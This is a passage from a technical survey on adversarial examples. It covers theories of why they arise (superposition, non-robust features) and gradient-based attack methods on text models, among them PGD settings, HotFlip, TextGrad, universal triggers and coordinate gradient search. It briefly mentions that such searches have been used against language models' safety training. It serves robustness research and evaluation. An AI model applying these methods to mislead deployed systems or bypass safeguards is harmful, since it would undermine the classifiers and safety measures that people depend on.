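In a simple example with four classes, each class has one input that measures the evidence for it, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A network with two dimensions might give the classes the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The score of class 1 is then x₁ − x₃, and that of class 2 is x₂ − x₄. For the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), the scores are 0.4 and 0.3, and the network correctly answers class 1. The perturbation that most raises the score of class 2 relative to class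 1 is proportional to (−1, 1, 1, −1). At a length of 0.06, it changes the input to (0.47, 0.43, 0.13, 0.07) and the scores to 0.34 and 0.36. The network now answers class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. In a network with four dimensions and no overlap between the class directions, each score would equal the evidence, and no perturbation of length 0.06 would change the answer for this input.

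Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a larger version of this task. They compared the formula with perturbations found by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the allowed radius whenever a step leaves it. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gradient in a linear network is the same everywhere, so a search that follows gradients could hardly end up far from the formula's direction. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula by itself does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

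Two networks that arrange their features alike should share their weaknesses, because rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves the best perturbation unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying how strongly the inputs were correlated in the training data. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of successful perturbations transferred from one to another. The rate was 33% when inputs were correlated in pairs, and 98% when a correlation across all classes forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

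They also removed the bottleneck by giving the network as many dimensions as classes, and 1,000 attempts then produced no adversarial input. Much of this result follows from how the task is defined. Without overlap, the scores track the evidence, so a perturbation that changes the network's answer also changes the correct answer and doesn't count as adversarial. The network still responds to its input, since removing the overlap shortens the gradient by about 30% in the four-class example. Superposition is therefore a better explanation of why sensitive directions involve irrelevant inputs than of why a gradient is long.

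Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, arguing that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them, and limited perturbations to 10% of the average input length. Networks with more superposition, meaning more features per dimension, were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped markedly when the features formed opposite pairs, as in the four-class example. Adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples to the training data, made the networks more robust and also reduced superposition.

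The evidence for superposition as an explanation is weaker in image classifiers of ordinary size. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between class directions to predict how a perturbation would affect the scores of uninvolved classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when they narrowed the network to 2 dimensions before its final scores, but this also reduced its accuracy to 58.7%. With 10 dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

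Gorton and Lewis could not count features directly in their image classifier, ResNet18, so they trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of learned features. The activity of more robust versions of the classifier was easier to rebuild. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but Shi and colleagues object that other differences between the classifiers might explain it. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found mixed results with a different measure, which counts features by how evenly the autoencoder spreads its activity over them. Adversarial training reduced the count by up to 60% on some ten-class tasks but doubled it in some cases on two-class tasks. Wide networks also tended to gain features while becoming more robust. If superposition were the main cause of adversarial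 vulnerability in all these networks, the count should have fallen in all of them.

Language models meet the basic condition for superposition. Llama 3 8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers to score more than 128,000 tokens, as Stevinson and colleagues note, so the directions for those tokens must overlap. For input embeddings, Shi and colleagues describe a similar result, a 2018 proof by Arora and colleagues that, under a simple model of how text arises, the embedding of a word with several senses is approximately a weighted sum of one vector per sense. Bereska and colleagues give two estimates of the number of features in an early layer of Pythia-70M, 5,600 and 10,000, both more than ten times the layer's 512 dimensions.

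But neither they, nor Stevinson and colleagues, nor Gorton and Lewis tested how a language model responds to adversarial perturbations. Embedding perturbations probably exploit overlap more easily than word changes do, since they can activate combinations of features that no sequence of tokens produces. But overlap between token directions is not necessarily a defect. If "big" and "large" have similar directions, a change that favours one should usually favour the other.

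### Predictive patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, and let the label y be +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that it predicts the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when each input x is given the allowed perturbation that lowers y·f(x) the most. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn non-robust features wherever the data contain them.

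Ilyas and colleagues analyse the idea mathematically for normally distributed data, and a small example shows how it produces a large gradient. Suppose that the first coordinate of an input averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The second coordinate is the better predictor, because its averages lie five standard deviations from zero instead of two. If the coordinates vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 250. A typical member of the first class scores 4 × 1 + 250 × 0.1 = 29. Lowering the second coordinate by 0.12 reduces the score by 30, to −1, which changes the predicted class. The first coordinate would have to fall by more than 7 to have the same effect. Even the most accurate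 classifier is therefore sensitive to small changes in the second coordinate, because its better predictor differs only slightly between the classes.

To find out whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 training images slightly so that a standard network took each one for a different class, and then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels were wrong, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original images. The perturbations must therefore have contained features that help to identify real cats and the other classes.

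The new labels in this version were random, and Goh showed that a little information from ordinary, visible features could leak into such a dataset. Ilyas and colleagues also made a stricter version, in which every class received the label of one fixed other class, so that visible features pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. Non-robust features would also explain why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by the original perturbations.

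*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions how useful these features are. Li and colleagues trained networks on images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and compared the results with training on normal images. They used ordinary labelled training and three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79% of normal performance under every method, while those trained on non-robust features fell to 31% under the worst method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This limits the claim that they are genuine properties of the world, but a network that relies on a shortcut is still vulnerable. The finding could matter more for language models, since they first learn by predicting text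 rather than from labels.

The more damaging objection is that some adversarial examples don't involve such features at all. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but from which a new network learns nothing. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call such cases adversarial bugs and estimate how common they are. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting point. They counted a perturbation as a bug of the original network if it barely affected the other four. Bugs made up a sizable share of successful perturbations at small radii, while at larger radii most perturbations altered features that all the networks used. Bugs were also fragile. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, about 86% of examples built not to transfer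 went back to their correct label, while about 95% of ordinary PGD examples stayed misclassified.

Ilyas and colleagues also reported that ordinary training produces much more robust models when the training images are stripped of non-robust features. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this experiment, ordinary training on the stripped images gave 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues believe the stripped images still contained non-robust features. Another possibility is that the data are only part of the cause of the models' sensitivity.

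Ilyas and colleagues worked only with images, but their definition also applies to text once someone specifies which changes are allowed. A classifier of film reviews might learn that a certain actor's name tends to appear in negative reviews. The name would be useful on average, but if someone added it to a positive review, it would count as evidence for the wrong label.

### Where the explanations agree and disagree

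The explanations can all be true of the same network. Data with many weak but predictive patterns give the network more features to store, limited width makes those features overlap, and a large number of input coordinates lets a searcher combine many small effects. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the relabelling experiment in terms of superposition, suggesting that the new network learned from the perturbations because they contained overlapping traces of useful features. The bugs of Crawford and colleagues could also fit, if they come from overlaps that arise by chance and differ between networks, as in the runs of Stevinson and colleagues with 5% transfer. Because the superposition account can accommodate both results, it is hard to refute with either.

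Ilyas and colleagues and Stevinson and colleagues disagree about what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it depends on the pattern in the data and on which changes are allowed. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the answer. Networks trained on identical data may therefore share few weaknesses if Stevinson and colleagues are right, whereas Ilyas and colleagues would expect them to share many. A mismatch of dimensions gives no reason to expect a perturbation to transfer between networks, because it concerns only the number of coordinates, not what they represent.

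The explanations make different predictions about width. Under Fort's law, wider embeddings give a searcher more control. If superposition is the cause, a wider network storing the same features should have less overlap between them and be harder to mislead. If non-robust data are the cause, width should matter little. Fort's results mostly support the first prediction, but the wider models were also larger in other respects, and the perturbations had no size limit. Stevinson and colleagues found that robustness fell as they put more classes into the same number of dimensions, but only in artificial networks. A fair test would be to train language models that differ only in width and measure how large a perturbation must be, relative to the embeddings, to change the next token.

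## Step size and number of steps

Measuring how large a perturbation must be to change a model's output requires a search, and a poor search makes the model look more robust than it is. How well a gradient search works depends largely on three settings: the radius ε, which is the largest total perturbation allowed; the step size α, which is the distance moved in one update; and the number of updates T.

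### One step and many steps

The one-step method, which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method, uses up the whole radius at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

Here g is the gradient of the loss for the correct answer, and every coordinate moves by ε in the direction that raises this loss. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) applies the same formula to the embedding vectors of a text. If the limit is on the total length of the perturbation instead of on each coordinate, the step becomes ε · g/|g|.

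PGD takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ)),

where gₜ is the gradient at the current point xₜ and Π returns the result to the allowed region. With a limit on each coordinate, Π cuts back any coordinate that has moved further than ε. With a limit on total length, it shrinks the whole perturbation, so if ε is 1 and a step brings the length to 1.25, Π multiplies the perturbation by 0.8. A targeted search subtracts the step instead of adding it.

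A search that starts at x can travel at most Tα. If Tα is less than ε, the search can't reach the edge of the allowed region, so it tests a smaller radius than the one stated. Successive steps rarely point the same way, so the search usually covers less than Tα. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that some standard step sizes left the perturbations well short of ε, and suggests treating the steps as a random walk, whose typical distance grows with the square root of T. Under that assumption, 100 steps cover about 10α, so α should be at least ε/10 rather than ε/100. Stevinson and colleagues chose a more generous setting of 50 steps of ε/4, which could cover more than twelve times the radius.

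In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) varied α while keeping T at 10. They used a small neural network that detects malicious network traffic from numerical data, not text. They averaged its accuracy over radii from 0 to 0.30, so a lower average means a stronger search.

| Search | Greatest distance the steps can cover | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step | the full radius | 0.713 |
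| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD did worse than a single step at every setting where its steps could not cover a distance of 0.30, and better at both settings where they could. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to steps being cut back at small radii, and consider the effect specific to this kind of data. A simpler explanation, which would apply equally to embeddings, may be that the steps did not go far enough. Ten steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.10, so at larger radii PGD searched only the middle of the region.

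### Why a step can be too long

According to the first-order estimate, a step of length α along the gradient raises the loss by α|g|. If the loss curves downward at a rate λ, the actual gain is

α|g| − λα²/2.

With |g| = 2 and λ = 4, a step of 0.5 raises the loss by 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. A step of 1.0 changes it by 2.0 − 2.0 = 0, and a step of 1.5 changes it by 3.0 − 4.5 = −1.5. The best step length is |g|/λ, here 0.5, and a step twice as long gains nothing. A one-step search with a radius of 1.5 would therefore lower the loss instead of raising it, even though its initial direction was right.

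*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives a condition for trusting the first-order estimate when a linear classifier takes a model's embedding as input. Let r be a bound on the error that curvature causes within the radius. The label can change if the predicted shift exceeds the margin plus r, and it cannot change if the shift is below the margin minus r. With a margin of 2 and r = 0.5, the label can change if the predicted shift is above 2.5 and cannot if it is below 1.5, but between those values the estimate is too imprecise to determine whether it can.

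Recomputing the gradient helps because a direction that looks useless at the start can become useful later. Suppose that moving a distance a in one direction and b in another raises the loss by

2a − 2a² + 2ab − b².

At the start the gradient is (2, 0), so a single step changes only a, follows the same curve as before, and gains at most 0.5. But once a reaches 0.5, the gradient is (0, 1), so the next step changes only b. Raising b to 0.5 gains another 0.25, then raising a to 0.75 gains 0.125, and raising b to 0.75 gains 0.0625. The search approaches the peak at a = b = 1, where the total gain is 1. The peak is 1.41 from the start, within the radius of 1.5 at which the single step lost 1.5.

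Each gain in this example is half the one before, because the gradient shrinks near the peak. PGD in its usual form does worse because its step size stays fixed when the gradient shrinks. With λ = 4 and α = 0.5, a step lowers the loss once the gradient along it falls below 1, and the search starts jumping back and forth across the peak.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, shrink the step size during the search. It starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves it if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then continues from the best point so far. On image classifiers, the loss under PGD with a fixed step size usually levelled off after a few steps, and even after 1,000 steps it stayed below the loss the adaptive version reached. They conclude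 that the number of steps is a misleading measure of a search's strength. However, the average difference was small. Across 43 models, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version and 54.00% under the adaptive one.

### Restarts

A loss can have many peaks, and a gradient search tends to climb one near its starting point. Researchers therefore run the search several times from random points within the radius and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but their losses were almost the same, with no outliers. The team takes this as evidence that no other method that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could exist.

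Extra restarts should then add little. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), increasing them from 5 to 20 lowered an image classifier's accuracy by only about 0.2%. But *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) warns that an accurate estimate may take thousands of steps. Both can be true if the loss levels off early for most inputs while a few change label only after many steps. Those few hardly affect the average loss, but each one lowers the percentage of inputs that survive the attack.

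### Experiments on text classifiers

*TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) adapts PGD to choose word replacements. It adjusts the probability of changing each token and the probability of each candidate replacement. A limit k on the number of changed tokens replaces PGD's radius. The loss is the margin, so it reaches zero when the label changes. The standard setting is 20 steps, with up to 10 restarts if the search fails.

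The success rate rose with the number of steps, and Hou and colleagues report that five steps were enough to beat the best competing method on all five of their datasets. Their own results do not quite support this for news classification, where one competitor changed the label of 74.70% of the texts and TextGrad, with all 20 steps, changed 74.51%. The limit k also had a large effect. For a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the success rates were:

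| Largest share of the text changed | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 31.56% | 56.78% | 77.73% | 88.74% | 93.51% | 95.81% |
| HotFlip | 9.26% | 27.48% | 39.80% | 49.65% | 56.07% | 59.96% |

Raising the limit from 5% to 10% added 25 points to TextGrad's success rate, while raising it from 25% to 30% added only 2, since few reviews were left to change. HotFlip chose from the same kind of candidate replacements, so much of its disadvantage probably comes from how it searches. A model that withstands HotFlip at a limit of 25% could easily fail against TextGrad at 15%.

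Without restarts, TextGrad's success rate fell by 2 to 6 points, depending on the dataset. That is more than the 0.2% difference for images, but the image test compared 5 restarts with 20, while the TextGrad test compared no restarts with 10. Most TextGrad searches needed few restarts, 1.6 to 1.8 on average.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, run PGD on the embeddings themselves. Their method, T-PGD, updates the perturbation δ by

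δ ← Proj(δ + α · g/|g|),

and converts the result into words after every step. A short step often leaves the words unchanged. T-PGD continues from the changed vector and not from the embedding of the old word, so small steps add up until a word changes. Yuan and colleagues argue that a single long step would more often land on a poor replacement, but they support this with a diagram and not a measurement.

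With a maximum of 500 steps, T-PGD changed the labels of 89.27% of the texts given to XLNet, a language model trained to classify film reviews, and used about 90 queries per text. At its full setting, it changed 97.29%, about eight percentage points more, but used about 211 queries per text, more than twice as many.

As a control, Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with random noise of the same mean and variance. Across four models, the noise changed 47% to 57% of the labels, compared with 94% to 97% for T-PGD. The gradient clearly helps, but random noise did far better than the calculation with 15,360 coordinates would suggest. This is probably because turning a noisy vector back into text can replace whole words, which is a much larger change than the noise itself, and because the search tries many such texts.

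Some of these successes are not errors by the model. When Hou and colleagues showed people 100 reviews altered by TextGrad, they gave the original label only 43.5% of the time. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, readers agreed with the original label for 68% of altered reviews and 92% of unaltered ones. More steps may therefore raise the success rate partly by changing what the texts mean.

The number of steps can also matter when the perturbations are used for training. *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (2021) compared perturbing BERT's embeddings in 20 steps with doing so in one, both from random starting points, and 20 steps worked better in most experiments.

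### How a weak search makes a model look robust

A search can miss a harmful perturbation because its settings were poor, so a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Hou and colleagues trained a BERT model on texts altered by TextFooler, a method that replaces words one at a time and checks the effect on the model's output. Under TextFooler attacks, the model's accuracy was 49.70%, compared with 15.98% for an ordinary model. Its accuracy fell to 16.03% under TextGrad attacks, so most of its apparent robustness was specific to TextFooler's way of searching.

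Overconfidence can mislead a search without making the model more robust. For example, a classifier with two labels and a margin of 2 gives its chosen label a probability of 0.88. A word change that reduces the margin to 1.5 lowers this probability to 0.82, which a search can easily detect. If all scores are ten times as large, the same change reduces the margin from 20 to 15, and the probability falls by only about 0.0000003. A search that uses probabilities can barely distinguish this change from a harmless one.

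*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a classifier of film reviews. Scaling up the classifier's scores raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.82% to 54.35% without changing any of its labels. Some training methods produce the same overconfidence by accident. A model trained with one of them kept 56.54% accuracy, so it appeared three times as robust as the ordinary model.

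Raina and colleagues then divided that model's scores by a constant, chosen so that its confidence matched its accuracy on labelled examples. They ran TextFooler on the rescaled copy and tested the original model on the resulting texts. Its accuracy fell to 18.36%, so nearly all of its advantage had come from disrupting TextFooler's search.

Gradient searches have the same weakness, since a confident model's loss gradient is close to zero. Croce and Hein examined an image classifier whose scores were so large that the computer rounded almost every entry of the gradient to zero. PGD was ineffective until they divided the scores by a constant. Their alternative loss avoids this by dividing the lead over the runner-up by the lead over the third-placed label. For the Soweto sentence, with scores of 2.0, 1.1, 0.5 and −0.1, the ratio is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. Multiplying every score by 10 gives 9/15, which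 is still 0.6.

Croce and Hein combined two adaptive gradient searches with two other methods, one of which uses no gradients, and tested over 50 image classifiers that other researchers had published as robust. For 13 of them, accuracy under attack was more than 10% lower than the published figure. Overstated robustness is thus common, at least for image classifiers, though the comparison does not separate the effect of step size from that of the loss or the choice of methods.

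A robustness figure is more convincing if it stays the same when the tester uses more steps, other step sizes and more restarts. Even then, all the searches could miss the same adversarial texts, so a method that doesn't use gradients is also worth trying.

### Token swaps

In a search over real tokens, the smallest possible move is to swap one token for another. The length of the move is the distance between their embeddings, and the search cannot shorten it. On the curved loss above, a swap of length 1.5 would set the search back by 1.5 even if it pointed exactly along the gradient, and few swaps do. A coordinate gradient search therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on some of them to find their true losses. Its budget consists of the number of rounds, the number of candidates it tests per round and the number of free tokens (those it may change).

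*Talking Nonsense* (2024) uses 20 free tokens and shortlists 256 replacements for each, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It tests 256 of these (about 5%) in each of 1,000 rounds, for a total of 256,000 tests. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which tries to recover the input behind a given output, tests 700 candidates per round for up to 700 rounds. Each round also needs one run of the model for the gradient, so the total is up to 490,700 runs.

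The two algorithms also differ in what they do when no candidate lowers the loss. *Talking Nonsense* adopts the best candidate of each round even if it is worse than the current text, so the loss can rise, which may help the search escape a local minimum. *GPT, But Backwards* accepts a swap only if the loss is lower than at the start of the round, so the loss never rises, but the search can get stuck.

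Progress should slow as good swaps become rarer. If 1% of the candidates would lower the loss, a round that tests 256 of them at random has a 92% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% would, the chance is 23%, and testing 700 candidates raises it to 50%. More free tokens provide more possible swaps, but a fixed number of tests then covers a smaller share of them.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how attack success depends on computation in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using tasks that included detecting spam and classifying film reviews. They appended ten tokens to each text and optimized them for that text alone. Success rose smoothly with computation, including in a test of up to 128 rounds on spam classifiers that had received a little adversarial training. On film reviews, the search succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million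 parameters, but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. The researchers set the search strength separately for each task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. The low rate against the larger model therefore depends on the search budget as well as the model, and a longer search would probably have succeeded more often.

The loss for a single text can stay flat for several rounds and then drop when the search finds a good swap, even if success over many texts rises smoothly. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) searched for prompts that make Pythia and OLMo models produce a chosen continuation exactly, including full sentences. It allowed at most 50 rounds and discarded every search that hadn't succeeded by then. Its prompts therefore cover only targets that were fairly easy to reach, and some of the discarded searches might have succeeded within the 1,000 rounds that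 *Talking Nonsense* allows.

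## From changed embeddings to actual words

Replacing a token changes its embedding much more than the perturbations that researchers usually test. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the distances between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a small version of BERT with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. They defined distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The two closest tokens are 0.030 apart. The median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106, and for 80% of tokens this distance is between 0.072 and 0.134. The perturbations in the study changed each coordinate by at most 0.001 or 0.002, which is 3–7% of the smallest distance and 1–2% of the median.

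### The gap between vectors and vocabulary

The simplest way to turn a changed vector back into text is nearest-token projection, which replaces the vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest. A vector remains closest to its original token if it has moved less than half the distance to the nearest other token. In BERT-tiny, projection therefore undoes any perturbation smaller than 0.015 per coordinate, whatever the text. For the median token, the limit is about 0.053.

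The region that Zhang and colleagues examined around each text thus contains no other text. For 95 of 100 film reviews, they certified that no perturbation of up to 0.002 would change the sentiment label, using an error bound that they partly estimated by sampling. Changing a single word might still change the label of any of those reviews, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations do not represent word substitutions.

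Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, found a similar gap in a larger model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They trained it on six tasks one after another, including news classification and headline writing. To see how embedding perturbations would look as text, they took one gradient step with a radius of 0.1 and replaced each changed vector with the token that had the highest cosine similarity to it. No token changed in any of the six tasks, and the original token's similarity was always at least 0.07 higher than the best alternative's. Yet in a separate test, embedding perturbations lowered the model's average score over the six tasks from 53.15 to 32.34. Liu and colleagues caution that projecting vectors back to tokens is only a rough check, not an attempt to find harmful words. Together, the two results show that a perturbation can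 change a model's output even when the closest text is still the original.

A token swap also has far fewer directions available than an embedding perturbation, which can point directly along the gradient. A vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows only 30,521 swaps at each position. If their directions were random in a 768-dimensional space, the best one would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with the gradient. A swap can partly make up for this by moving the embedding farther than a perturbation does.

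The choice is even narrower if the replacement has to keep the meaning. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) counted neighbours in a set of 65,713 word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. On average, a word had 0.72 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Among words with at least one such neighbour, the average was 2.63, which means that roughly 73% of words had none.

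### HotFlip: estimating every swap at once

HotFlip considers only changes that end on a real token, so it needs no projection. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector has an entry for every token, so the first-order estimate for replacing token a with token b is the entry for b minus the entry for a, or

(e_b − e_a)·g,

where g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. One forward and one backward run of the model provide this estimate for every swap at every position.

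Ebrahimi and colleagues treat inserting a character as a series of swaps, because every later character in the word moves one place to the right. They treat deletion the same way, except that the later characters move left. An edit with many swaps would tend to have a larger estimate, so HotFlip divides the estimate by √(2N), where N is the number of swaps.

HotFlip uses a beam search to combine several edits. It keeps a fixed number of partly edited texts (ten in the main experiment) and computes a new gradient for each. It then extends them with the most promising edits and keeps the ten sequences of edits with the highest total estimates. For a 200-character text, a 70-character alphabet and up to 20 edits, this takes about 10 × 20 = 200 forward runs and as many backward runs. Testing every possible swap for each of the 200 partly edited texts would take 200 × 200 × 70 = 2.8 million forward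 runs.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on the news classifier from the Soweto example. They let it change at most 10% of the characters, and only where the result was not another word in the vocabulary. To produce a wrong label with at least 50% confidence, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a 200-character item. The one-letter edits to "mood" and "opposition" were therefore unusually easy cases. HotFlip still succeeded on more than 90% of the items when the wrong label had to reach 90% confidence. About 80% of its edits replaced a character, and deletions were twice as common as insertions among the rest.

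HotFlip was far less successful with whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues applied it to a classifier of film reviews under three rules intended to preserve the meaning. The old and new words had to have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8 and be the same part of speech, and the search could not replace function words or swap one form of a word for another. It found only 41 adversarial reviews with one or two changed words, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. In two of the five examples they print, the search replaced a positive word in a very negative review with a stronger one, such as "good" with "terrific".

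The low figure could mean that the classifier was robust or that the rules left HotFlip with almost no changes to try. The second explanation is probably more important, because when Hou and colleagues tested HotFlip under looser rules, it changed about 60% of the labels, even against a stronger classifier.

### Why searches test their candidates

HotFlip ranks swaps by their estimates, and a small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that each embedding has only two numbers, that the present token is at the origin, and that the aim is to raise the loss. The gradient is (1, −2), and the candidates are b = (0.5, −0.5) and c = (2, 0). The first-order estimates are

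b: 0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−2) = 1.5

c: 2 × 1 + 0 × (−2) = 2.0

so c ranks first. Now suppose that the loss curves downward, and that the true change is the estimate minus half the squared distance from the origin. The squared distances are 0.5 and 4. Choosing b therefore raises the loss by 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, while choosing c raises it by 2.0 − 2.0 = 0.

A search that relied on the estimate alone would pick c and gain nothing. If it shortlisted both tokens and ran the model on each, it would pick b. The estimate doesn't penalize distance, so a distant token can rank high even though the estimate is least reliable for distant tokens.

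*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons to expect such errors in practice. The embeddings of synonyms may not be close, so even a harmless-looking replacement can change the embedding a lot. Many networks also contain kinks, which a gradient at a single point does not reveal. Lei and colleagues also prove that finding the best combination of replacements exactly is NP-hard, even for some simple classifiers, so in practice searches use estimates to narrow down the candidates and test only those that remain.

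Wallace and colleagues took this approach when they searched for triggers, word sequences such as "zoning tapping fiennes" that change the label of many texts at once. Their search starts by placing a neutral sequence, "the the the", in front of a batch of reviews. It averages the gradient over the batch and uses it to shortlist replacements for each position. Then, moving from left to right, it measures the actual loss on the batch at each position and keeps the best sequences. Wallace and colleagues also tried PGD, but the search with first-order estimates converged faster. They excluded words that express sentiment, since the search could otherwise return something like "amazing". One trigger word lowered the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten lowered it to 13%. On negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

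Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, adapted the method to get correct answers from a model instead of wrong ones. They tested how much BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained to fill in missing words, had already learned about tasks such as sentiment classification. AutoPrompt adds a few tokens and a blank after each review, and adjusts the tokens so that the model fills the blank with a word associated with the right label. At each step, it ranks the whole vocabulary for one position by w·g, where w is a candidate's embedding and g is now the gradient of the log-probability of the right label. It can leave out the current token's embedding because including it would change every candidate's estimate by the same amount.

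AutoPrompt then runs the model once for each of the top k candidates and keeps the best. With k = 100, this takes 100 runs, compared with about 50,000 to test RoBERTa's entire vocabulary. It also uses one batch of reviews for the shortlist and another for the test, so a token that happens to suit the first batch is less likely to be chosen. The best prompt for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", followed by the blank. With it, the model classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a sensible prompt that the researchers had written. BERT improved from 63.2% to 82.3%. The researchers did not change either model's weights.

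Coordinate gradient search follows the same pattern, but it tests a random selection of shortlisted swaps across the prompt instead of working on one position at a time. Researchers have also used such searches against the safety training of language models.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, measured how good these shortlists are. They used coordinate gradient search on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to find texts that strongly activate features that sparse autoencoders had identified inside the model. For 50 of these features, they returned to earlier points in the search, drew new candidates from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, and checked which ones increased the activation.

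The improvements were spread almost evenly over all 1,024 ranks, whereas accurate estimates would have put most of them near the top. The largest improvements did cluster near the top, however, and when the researchers drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, those with better estimates were more likely to help. The estimate is therefore informative but too noisy to identify the best swap. It was particularly poor at recognizing useful punctuation and formatting tokens.

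### GBDA: optimizing a mixture of tokens

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, avoid choosing individual tokens until the end of the search. Their method, GBDA, assigns a score to every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. A softmax turns the scores at each position into probabilities πⱼ, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings,

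e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼeⱼ.

If one token has all the probability, the average is that token's embedding. Because the average changes smoothly with the probabilities, ordinary gradient descent can adjust every position at once. The drawback is the large number of scores, about 1.5 million for a 50-token text with BERT's vocabulary.

A mixture can mislead the search, because the model's response to an average embedding is not the average of its responses to the tokens. In the two-dimensional example, an equal mixture of b and c is (1.25, −0.25), which raises the loss by 1.75 − 0.81 = 0.94. Picking b or c with equal probability would raise it by either 1.25 or 0, for an average of 0.625. A search that optimized the mixture would therefore overestimate the effect of the resulting text.

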